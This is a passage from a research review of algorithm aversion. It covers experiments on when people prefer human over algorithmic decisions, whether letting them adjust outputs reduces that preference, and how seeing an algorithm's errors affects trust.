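- It has social risk if the customer may lose status in front of bystanders, for instance by struggling with a check-in robot in a hotel lobby.

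The table gives the estimated effect of replacing the human with a machine. Zero means customers saw no difference, and a more negative number means they viewed the machine less favorably.

| Type of risk | Humanlike: without → with the risk | Warm: without → with | Competent: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | −0.60 → −0.38 | −0.23 → −0.26 (no clear change) | −0.17 → −0.06 |
| Psychological | −0.64 → −0.48 | −0.27 → −0.19 | −0.16 → +0.03 |
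| Social | −0.56 → −0.54 (no clear change) | −0.20 → −0.38 | −0.14 → −0.42 |

Functional and psychological risk mostly weakened the negative view of machines, while social risk mostly strengthened it. Miederer and colleagues suggest that customers value a machine's consistency when a poor result is possible, and value its inability to judge them when they might feel embarrassed. When other people are watching, an unfamiliar machine can make customers look clumsy, and they blame the machine.

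If these explanations are right, people don't always want a human where there is risk. Someone who has to reveal a humiliating debt, for example, may prefer to type it into a program. But the results don't transfer easily to public decisions, because they concern how customers perceive machines, and a customer can find a robot competent and still want a person to decide on surgery. The analysis also doesn't measure how severe the harm could be, because two coders marked each risk only as present or absent. And like the comparison of MRI scans with weather forecasts, it can't separate the effect of risk from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

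### Whether the machine seems able and the task seems personal

Research on the kind of task covers far more people. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only when the AI seems more capable at the task and personal treatment seems unnecessary.

Consistent with this, people on average preferred AI in tasks that met both conditions (d = 0.27) and humans in the rest (d = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging the AI would respond more favorably than one judging the human about 58% of the time in tasks that met both conditions, and about 36% of the time in the others.

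MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending movies because these tasks feel personal, even though AI does them at least as well as people. People also doubt that AI can do a good job of running an experiment with human participants, though that task is not especially personal.

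Failing either condition seems to be enough to produce aversion. In a version of the analysis without eight extreme results, Qin and colleagues report separate averages for all four combinations:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

These two sources of aversion call for different responses. If people prefer a human decision-maker because they think humans are more accurate, a public trial of the program could change their minds or prove them right. But a lower average error rate doesn't satisfy people who want a decision-maker to consider their circumstances.

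The framework predicts individual cases less well. Even among tasks where AI seems capable and personal treatment unnecessary, results vary so much that a new study could easily find a slight aversion. Coders also rated each task for capability and personal treatment, and their ratings may not match what the participants thought. According to MIT Sloan, a recruiter may see résumé screening as impersonal while applicants see it as very personal. An agency that asks only its own staff whether a task needs a personal touch could therefore misjudge the public. Qin and colleagues did not test stakes as a separate factor, so their results cannot show whether serious consequences add to aversion after accounting for capability and personal treatment.

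### Measurement and intuition

Experiments by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann help explain why people think algorithms can do some tasks but not others. The researchers distinguish objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, from subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition. People readily credit machines with logic but not with feelings, so they expect algorithms to do worse at subjective tasks.

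In one experiment, researchers placed four advertisements on Facebook, each offering financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human version and only 0.5% on the algorithmic one.

Stakes are unlikely to explain this difference, because bad financial advice can cost somebody their savings, while the German students rated dating among the least serious of the six services. But a click on an advertisement is weak evidence of a demand for human control. Facebook's software influences who sees which advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed. Millions of Americans also use dating websites that rely on algorithms to find partners, as Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out, so people who prefer a human matchmaker in an advertisement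 may still use an algorithm.

A cleaner experiment kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index and could rely on an algorithm's advice. Some read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Castelo and colleagues report an average reliance of 0.41 under the objective description and 0.22 under the subjective one. This gap nearly disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) also describes a further test of the dating advertisement, in which more people clicked on the algorithm's offer when the text said that quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date.

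These experiments show that beliefs about a task can change how much people rely on an algorithm even when the task and its stakes stay the same. They don't show that the new beliefs are correct. An agency could increase acceptance of a parole algorithm by describing parole as a matter of measurement, but this would not improve the algorithm's decisions.

Puzzlingly, the need for human skills made no difference in the experiment with six services, perhaps because the students knew both success rates and didn't have to guess from the kind of task how well the program would do. But Castelo and colleagues found that when a task seems subjective, people are less inclined to believe evidence that an algorithm does it better, so stating the success rates may not fully remove the effect of the kind of task. The six-service experiment also had only 143 students, so it could have missed a moderate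 effect.

### Patients who feel their case is unique

Medicine is a useful test because it combines high stakes with a need for personal treatment. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human, and were willing to pay less for it. It attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI will overlook what is special about a patient.

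Several experiments by Longoni and colleagues support this explanation over one based on stakes. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. An illness is no less dangerous when a stranger has it, so if danger alone made people want a human, they should have wanted one for the stranger too. Caring less about the stranger could also explain that result, but not why describing the care as personalized removed the resistance when people were the patients themselves.

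In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020), the psychologist Mark Pezzo and his colleague Jason Beckstead questioned how strong the resistance is. They looked again at three of the experiments, which dealt with screening for skin cancer, assessing a possible emergency and implanting a pacemaker. Participants compared a human provider with an alternative, either another human or a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7, where a score above 4 meant they preferred the alternative. The researchers also varied how well the alternative performed.

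| Service | Computer slightly better than the human | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so on the whole participants preferred the computer when it was better. Longoni and colleagues had described people as resistant even then, because a better human got higher scores than an equally good computer, and both descriptions fit the data. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) wrote that resistance is one of several considerations people weigh, and that they had never meant it as a flat refusal. Performance mattered more here, with an effect two to three times as large as that of whether the alternative was a human or a computer.

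These figures also give no sign that resistance grows with the stakes. A pacemaker implant is surely more frightening than a skin screening, but the slightly better computer got its highest score for the implant. The comparison is rough, because each service was tested in a separate experiment and the pacemaker experiment used complication rates instead of accuracy rates.

For a health ministry, the points the two sides agree on matter more than their dispute. Most people will accept a medical program that is clearly better than doctors, but some of its advantage in accuracy may be needed to overcome their reluctance to use a machine. A program that is only as good as doctors will probably meet resistance unless it supports a doctor or visibly adapts to the patient.

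### Moral decisions

People may also want to reserve moral decisions for humans. Bigman and Gray (2018) state this conclusion in the title of their paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, one of the works Qin and colleagues reviewed. This aversion would help explain why the students rejected the program more often for driving, scans and criminal files, which can all raise moral questions that weather forecasts do not.

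Moral decisions are often high-stakes too. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz (2021) tested three scenarios, including the allocation of ventilators to Covid-19 patients. Filiz and colleagues report that participants in that study had little wish to use an algorithm in moral scenarios such as this one. A wrong allocation can kill somebody, so it is unclear whether people objected to a machine making a moral choice or a dangerous one. To find out, researchers would need to test a moral choice with minor consequences, such as which of two employees deserves the last parking space.

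There is also evidence that people accept a machine's moral advice too easily. In online experiments by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), reported in *Zombies in the Loop?*, participants had to resolve an ethical dilemma and received advice from an algorithm. They trusted the advice even when they knew nothing about the algorithm's training data or had learned something about it that should have made them suspicious.

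People may tolerate a machine as a moral adviser because a person still makes the decision. If so, the demand for human control is mainly about who has authority and who answers for the result. A court could formally meet that demand by letting a judge sign whatever a program recommends. But if the judge trusts the program as readily as these participants trusted theirs, the signature would do little to reduce the risk.

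### Prison, mortgages, jobs and insurance

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, randomly assigned 777 adults in the United States to a scenario about one of four decisions that can seriously affect people's lives: a prison sentence, a mortgage, a job application or a health insurance premium. Each scenario involved estimating a risk, such as that of a prisoner reoffending or a borrower defaulting. Participants rated separately how acceptable it was for a human and for an automated system to make this estimate. The table gives the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

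| Decision | Human | Automated system | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% | 1 |

Participants found automated systems least acceptable for prison sentences, but fewer than half were happy with a human assessing prisoners either. They preferred a human much more strongly for jobs and mortgages, although losing one's freedom is generally worse than missing out on a job. This makes it doubtful that high stakes create the demand for human control, as a poll about automated systems alone might suggest. For insurance, the researchers found no significant preference.

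The participants' comments fit the idea that people want a human where they expect individual circumstances to matter. Some wrote that only a person can recognize an applicant's soft skills, or that a human lender could make allowances for immigrants and gig workers with a short credit history. But participants also saw dangers in human judgment, including prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas. Some thought an automated system would keep negative emotions toward prisoners out of the assessment. The demand for human control thus depends on people's opinions of both the human decision-makers and the machine.

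The four scenarios do not isolate the effect of stakes, because they also differ in the kind of decision and in the reputation of the institutions involved. Bosri and colleagues also gave no error rates for the humans or the systems at this stage, so participants who preferred a human may have assumed that the human was more accurate. The study still gives reason not to assume that demand for human control rises with the stakes.

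### Separating stakes from the kind of task

An analyst can separate the effect of stakes from that of the kind of task by varying the harm an error causes within one task while holding the odds of error fixed. Filiz and colleagues suggest comparing MRI scans for life-threatening conditions with scans for less severe ones. Suppose a hospital asks 800 people whether a program or a doctor should look for a growth on a scan. The program finds 90 of every 100 growths, and doctors find 85. Half the people read that a missed growth causes mild discomfort until the next checkup, and half read that it can be fatal.

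The hospital can vary the apparent kind of task at the same time, as Castelo and colleagues did with the stock index. Half of each group reads that finding a growth is a matter of measuring size and density, and the other half reads that it requires a feel for the individual patient. This produces four groups of 200. The percentages below are invented and show the share of each group that chose the doctor.

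| | A missed growth causes discomfort | A missed growth can be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Described as measurement | 20% | 24% |
| Described as a feel for the patient | 40% | 44% |

In this example, the description of the task adds 20 percentage points and the higher stakes add four. With groups of this size, the margin of error on each effect is about six points, so the effect of stakes could be due to chance. The hospital should then give more thought to how the program takes account of individual patients than to how dangerous the disease is. If the bottom row were 30% and 50%, stakes would matter mainly where the task seems to call for a person, and neither explanation would be enough by itself.

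If higher stakes raise the share of people choosing a human from 17% to 31%, an experiment with 75 people per group has only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance threshold. An 80% chance requires about 160 people per group, or about 580 if the true effect is half as large.

As in the rent survey, the hospital should also ask people what success rates they expect in practice. If those who read about a fatal disease give doctors a higher figure, the stakes changed their estimate of doctors' accuracy, so the hospital cannot attribute the result to stakes alone.

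The hospital can also swap the success rates for another 800 people, so that doctors find 90 growths and the program finds 85. If nearly everyone in this group chooses the doctor, people are responding strongly to accuracy, and the earlier preference for a doctor reflected other concerns that carried limited weight. If the share choosing the doctor barely changes, most people are choosing for reasons other than accuracy, or they don't believe the figures.

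## Testing whether the chance to adjust outputs meets the demand

People who choose a human for reasons other than accuracy may want some say in the result. If so, an agency might be able to keep its algorithm, rather than replace it with a person, by offering adjustability, the power to change the algorithm's output freely or within limits. Researchers can test this by offering the same algorithm with and without that power and comparing how many people accept it each way.

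### Forecasting test scores

The best-known test comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). The researchers asked 288 people at a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school seniors on a standardized math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favorite subject and how many of their friends were not going to college. They could also use a statistical model that relied on the same nine facts, which analysts had built from the records of thousands of students. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

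Participants' bonuses depended on their accuracy. An average error of up to 5 percentiles earned $5, and the bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of error, so anyone off by more than 25 received no bonus. An average error of 17.5 percentiles earned $2.

Three randomly chosen groups had to commit themselves before the first forecast, either to the model or to their own judgment. The groups differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts:

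| If they chose the model, participants could | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| change nothing | 32% |
| move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |

A fourth group didn't have to choose. Its members saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

The group that could not change the model made larger errors than any other and earned less. Its members were no worse at forecasting, but most of them had turned the model down. They may not have been averse to algorithms in the strict sense. They knew the model's average error was 17.5 but did not know their own, so many may have sincerely expected to do better. They were also choosing between the model and their own forecasts, not another person's. Logg and colleagues found that people favor their own estimates over a stranger's, so some of the refusals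 may reflect self-confidence more than distrust of the model.

### Two percentiles or ten

Dietvorst and colleagues next varied how much people could adjust the model's output. They gave 816 people the same task online, with a top bonus of 50 cents. Only 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its output, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2.

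If people wanted to adjust the model to correct its mistakes, they should have valued a limit of 10 percentiles much more than a limit of 2. Suppose the model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and someone moves every forecast in the right direction by as much as the rules allow. With a limit of 2, the average error can't fall below 15.5, which earns the same 20 cents as an error of 17.5. With a limit of 10, it could fall as low as 7.5, which earns 40 cents. Being allowed to adjust by 2 percentiles was therefore worth almost nothing in money, yet it raised the share choosing the model by 21 percentage points. Those who chose the model also used only part of their limit, moving its forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles when the limit was 2 and 5 percentiles when it was 10.

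Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it. The data fit this well, though not perfectly. With about 208 people in each group, raising the limit from 2 to 10 percentiles could plausibly increase the share choosing the model by up to 12 points, which is less than the 21 points gained by going from no adjustment to 2. A bigger doubt is that each participant saw only one limit. Someone offered two percentiles who never hears of ten can't easily tell whether two is a small amount, and people might prefer more if they could compare the limits side by side.

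The job seekers studied by Wang and colleagues likewise valued a human re-review about equally whether the hiring system made few mistakes or many. In both experiments, having a human who could change the output mattered much more to people than how much error that human could correct. If people respond this way outside experiments, their demand for control will track actual risk poorly, because a human who can change very little can't remove much risk.

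People also want to be able to adjust forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others a previous participant's forecasts, and told both groups that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%. The chance to adjust forecasts seems to make people more willing to use any forecasts other than their own, so the increase for algorithms doesn't prove that it reduces a specific dislike of them.

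### Choosing again after using the model

The participants in these experiments chose before they had any experience with the model. Since people may turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, Dietvorst and colleagues ran a third experiment in which 818 people used the model first. For ten forecasts, half had to accept the model's figures, a quarter could adjust each figure by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Those who could make changes were more satisfied with the procedure, and they were about equally satisfied with or without the limit.

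Participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. Among those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change them. Having had some control may have made people more willing to give it up, but the difference could also be because the people who couldn't change the model's forecasts had made none themselves, so they had not found out how hard the task was.

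The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model, moved by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| The model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Own judgment alone | 24.5 |

The gap between the first two methods could be due to chance. Because people picked their own method, the other gaps could partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

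### Replications and rival remedies

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 bicycles an hour, and the model was off by about 80. The share of people who chose the model was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles.

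Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could have the same effect. Half of the participants saw graphs of how the model worked, for example how predicted rentals rose or fell with the temperature. Of the people who had to choose, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 180 people made the choice, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 18. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have a decision to make, and some may have paid little attention. Still, the result gives officials no evidence that publishing a program's logic will satisfy people who want control.

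Another option is to give people a say in how the algorithm is built. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) calls this process control and distinguishes it from outcome control, the power to change or appeal the model's predictions. Letting users choose which type of algorithm to train made them more willing to rely on the model, but letting them change the facts it used did not. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to rely on it than people who had only one.

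This project had more trouble replicating the earlier findings than Bohlen and colleagues did. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later account of the project, reports that the experiments only partly confirmed the findings on outcome control, and describes difficulties in reproducing them with participants from the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Dietvorst and colleagues found a clear effect with participants from Mechanical Turk, and Bohlen and colleagues found one with participants from Prolific, so the platform alone probably doesn't explain the difficulties. The basic effect of adjustability seems real, but an agency should not expect a gain of 20 points or more every time.

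People also like to control an AI that works alongside them. In an experiment reported in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game in which they earned a bonus for each dish they delivered with an AI partner's help. They tried a partner whose behavior they could set, one with fixed settings and one with hidden settings. They usually chose the partner they could control, which they also judged more predictable and more effective.

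Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23 standard deviations). Remedies that changed the setting in which people deal with the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55), but this category is broad, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect of letting people adjust outputs. Capogrosso and colleagues list two remedies among the most promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Both could make people accept a bad algorithm as easily as a good one, so the analysis doesn't show whether a government ought to reduce aversion.

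### What people will trade for a say

People may have to give up some control to get a better result. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) studied this trade-off in three experiments with 211, 210 and 210 people (631 in all, although the abstract gives 841). Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). For each option, the experiments independently varied the quality of the result and whether the participant had the final say or the decision took effect automatically.

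In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they had a real £1 to invest, with the same two rates. The third was about finding a romantic partner, and the expert or algorithm was 75% or 95% accurate in making a match. The table gives the change in the average score when the algorithm offered the higher return or accuracy.

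| Decision | Algorithm gives the better result | Algorithm leaves the final say to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Investing, real £1 | +2.0 | no clear effect |
| Dating, imagined | +1.3 | +1.7 |

The same two features made the human expert more attractive, by roughly similar amounts. So people gave up control over an investment quite readily for a better return, but they cared more about having the final say over a date than about getting a better match. When the expert and the algorithm offered equal control over the date, participants slightly preferred the expert.

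These results don't show how much quality people will generally give up for control. A return of 21% is seven times as high as one of 3%, and control might have looked more important if the choice had been between 10% and 12%. Very little real money was involved, too. At the promised rates, the better return was worth only 18 pence more on £1. Few people would worry about losing their say over £1, but they might worry about losing it over a pension.

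This appears to conflict with the test-score experiments, in which a trivial amount of control made a large difference. One likely reason is that the participants had different alternatives. The forecasters could reject the model and make the forecasts themselves, so accepting a model they couldn't change meant giving up a task they could have done, whereas the investors were going to hand the work to someone else either way.

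### Forecasters and applicants

Most of the evidence for adjustability comes from people who forecast high school seniors' scores for pay. The seniors took no part in the experiments, and the forecasts had no effect on them. If a college used such a model to select students, an admissions officer could adjust its scores, but applicants could not. An applicant who wants human control wants somebody to be able to correct a mistake about her. She may not accept the model just because the officer feels more comfortable using it.

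The experiments by Schaap and Bosse put participants somewhat closer to the position of such an applicant, since the decisions were about their own money or their own date. But participants could still choose who made the decision, which people who apply for a benefit or come before a parole board usually can't do.

In the conference poster *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) did ask people to imagine being subject to an automated decision. In the first experiment, 295 people imagined applying for a bank loan and chose between a human check before they heard the decision and an appeal to a human afterwards. They tended to prefer the check, even though an appeal gives a rejected applicant a second chance. In the second experiment, with 974 people, the researchers told some participants that a human revision could also turn a favorable decision into an unfavorable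 one. This made them more likely to choose the appeal.

So people's preferences about who checks, and when, can change once they consider how the check might affect them. To learn whether adjustability would satisfy applicants, an agency would have to ask them about the arrangement it is considering, such as a loan officer who can raise or lower a credit score by up to 20 points, and none of these experiments did so.

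### Is a small adjustment only a show of control?

People accepted the model almost as readily when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, though the smaller limit gave them hardly any power to prevent a bad forecast. If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and she really belongs at the 20th, the user can lower the forecast only to 58. An institution could exploit this by adding a token adjustment to a dangerous program, which would calm objectors without making the program any safer.

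There is also evidence that giving people more power to change outputs doesn't necessarily add safety. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the test-score task to 292 people in Switzerland, who could get forecasts from the model or from another person. Participants knew that both sources were equally accurate. When they had to accept the forecasts unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could change them freely, the share choosing the model rose by 7 percentage points, but the average error across both sources also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants were slightly less likely to change the worst forecasts, those off by at least 26 percentiles, than the better ones (60% against 64%). They had only the facts that the model had already used, so they had little information to help them spot its biggest mistakes.

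Dietvorst and colleagues have a reply to the charge that this control is empty. They acknowledge that adjustments often made the model's forecasts worse, but argue that people who could adjust were still more accurate overall, because more of them used the model. A rough calculation combines the choices from their second experiment with the errors from their third. If 47% of people use the model alone and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is

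0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5 percentiles.

If 71% use the model with a limit of 10, it is

0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 19.8 percentiles.

Sele and Chugunova found no such benefit because the alternative to their model was just as accurate. Persuading people to use the model couldn't improve the forecasts, so only bad adjustments could affect accuracy.

The reply therefore holds only if the algorithm is better than what people would otherwise use and people are free to refuse it. By the same calculation, the average error would be 18.2 if everybody had to use the model unchanged. In the first round of the third experiment, when nobody could refuse the model, people who had to use it unchanged did better than people who could change it freely, and about as well as those with a limit of 10. A hospital whose doctors can ignore a diagnostic program may well make its patients safer by letting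 the doctors adjust it. A benefits agency that runs every claim through a program can't use this argument directly. It could argue that claimants and staff would otherwise press for a less accurate system, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees who have to use an unchangeable algorithm may become dissatisfied or push for a change. That is a reasonable political prediction, but the experiments did not test it.

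It also matters whether people know how little they can change. The participants in these experiments knew, because they had to type out a sentence stating the rule before they began, so it would be odd to say they were deceived into accepting so little control. The charge of deception is much more serious when an agency tells the public that "a human is in control" without mentioning that the human can move a score by only two points.

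A tight limit restricts good corrections as much as bad ones. This does little harm when the person has no information beyond what the algorithm uses, as in the test-score task. But a caseworker may know that a claimant missed a deadline because she was in the hospital. If the program's data lacks that fact, a two-point adjustment will be too small to correct the error. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can sometimes improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

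## Testing what a visible error does to the demand

People who want to adjust an algorithm's output usually expect it to make mistakes. Seeing it make one may make them want a human to decide even more, even if the human makes more mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in the 2015 paper that introduced the term "algorithm aversion". They let some people watch a statistical model make predictions before choosing whether to rely on it.

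### Watching the model at work

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant would rank among classmates on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. The model's predictions were based on the same facts and the records of hundreds of past students.

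The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the correct answer after each. Another saw 15 forecasts by the model along with the correct answers. A third made forecasts and also saw the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

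People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The test results imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between those who had seen both the human and the model's forecasts and those who had not seen the model's. Yet the model was more accurate, and in the three experiments with business school applicants, human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's.

The largest experiment used the task of ranking US states by departing airline passengers, which Logg and colleagues later borrowed. The model's advantage was much bigger here. In practice it was off by 4.4 ranks on average, compared with 8.3 for the participants. A total of 1,036 people recruited online then chose whose forecast would count for one more state, with a top bonus of $1. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the number who chose the model in each group, from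 which these shares follow:

| What participants saw in practice | Participants | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The true gap is plausibly between 8 and 21 points. Whether people had seen their own mistakes made no clear difference to their choices.

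The people who saw only the model's forecasts had some reason to reject it, because they knew that it made mistakes but not how many they would make themselves. Those who also made their own forecasts could compare the two, and 230 of the 255 had seen the model do better. The reported tests imply that only about 45% of these 230 chose the model. The rest gave up money, since the model's forecast earned 49 cents on average and a participant's own earned 30.

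The effect was smaller in the airline experiment, where the model was far ahead, than in the first experiment, where its lead was modest. People may therefore give some weight to how much better an algorithm is. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments also differed in their task, their participants and the number of forecasts at stake.

In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant. Watching the model still made them less likely to pick it, so pride in one's own judgment is not the whole explanation either.

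### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

Joseph Simmons, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people want algorithms to be perfect and expect them to be. Expectations in the airline experiment were too high. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would rank 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. But in a smaller version of the experiment, people who had watched the model said it had performed about as well as they expected. They answered after making their choice and may have misremembered their expectations, but their answers suggest they were not badly disappointed.

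In every group that answered the question, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This contradicts the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's alternative explanation from 1986, that people believe algorithms are bound to err while a human could be perfect. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, watching it forecast reduced the share choosing it from 63% to 55%.

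People may choose a human over an algorithm without believing that humans are perfect. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that people will accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts in return for a higher chance of very good ones. People may also judge an algorithm against a target instead of against the human alternative. In another experiment Chicago Booth describes, participants stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually missed their performance goal.

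Dietvorst and colleagues favor the explanation that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person. In the airline experiment, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged 3.75 among people who had seen nothing and 3.34 among those who had watched only the model. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.92 without practice and 2.78 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

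Other answers in the same data make the contrast less sharp. People who had watched only the model expected it to get 15 states exactly right, half as many as people who had seen nothing expected. People who had practiced alone expected to get 8 right themselves, also half as many as people who had seen nothing, so they had evidently noticed their own mistakes. When the human was somebody else, seeing that person's forecasts lowered confidence in them from 3.11 to 2.79, while seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. Some of the apparent leniency toward humans may therefore come from people being lenient toward themselves.

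Lost confidence also doesn't explain the whole effect. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially after watching the model perform. They seem to have treated human judgment as the default and wanted a clear reason to choose otherwise.

Another possible explanation is that people expect humans to learn from their mistakes and machines to repeat them. Participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Cade Massey, another of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that neither half of this belief is necessarily true, since models can improve and people often don't. The ratings alone can't show that the belief made anyone abandon the model. A separate online experiment provides a better test because it varied whether an adviser visibly learned. People relied equally on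 an unfamiliar human and an unfamiliar algorithm, but differently after seeing them make errors. Showing that the adviser could learn offset the effect of seeing errors.

This suggests a remedy for agencies that correct a program after a mistake. If the correction lowered the error rate, the agency can publish the rates from before and after, which would give people who assumed the program would keep repeating the mistake a reason to reconsider.

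### When people forgive an algorithm

The basic effect has held up, which matters because psychology has a poor record of replication. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes experimental psychology before the mid-2010s as full of small samples and barely significant results. The airline experiment looks stronger. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it as a larger repeat of their own study because some similar studies had given weaker results, and the reanalysis confirmed their figures. According to *Replication report resources*, the only published replication, done later by another team, found an effect of similar size. That team also found that time pressure made people more willing to keep using the model.

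However, the effect may have less to do with machines than with novelty. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 594 people to read about a test of college admissions. Either an admissions officer or a computer program had to pick out the 30 students who had failed to graduate from a group of 100 former students. In both versions, the officer or program missed 16 of the 30.

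The researchers also varied which method the story presented as normal. Some participants read that the college had relied on a human officer for ten years, that about 85% of colleges did the same, and that switching would take a lot of time and money. Others read the same details about a program. People judged the program's mistakes more harshly than the officer's when human officers were the norm. This bias shrank or disappeared when programs were the norm, and people recommending a method for the future were even biased against humans who had erred. A second experiment, about quality checks on loudspeakers, brought the total to 1,199 participants.

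Tariq and colleagues interpret this as a bias against whichever option is the alternative, but part of it may be sensible caution. Ten years of use is some evidence that a method works, so a failure should count for more against a new method with no record. Participants also read that colleges depended on the usual method, which is a good reason to keep it after a bad test. The experiments changed these features together, so they can't show how much of the leniency was mere habit.

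In some experiments, people also did not abandon an algorithm after it made an error. Logg and colleagues cite older work in computer science in which people still preferred an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through successive forecasts with an adviser that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

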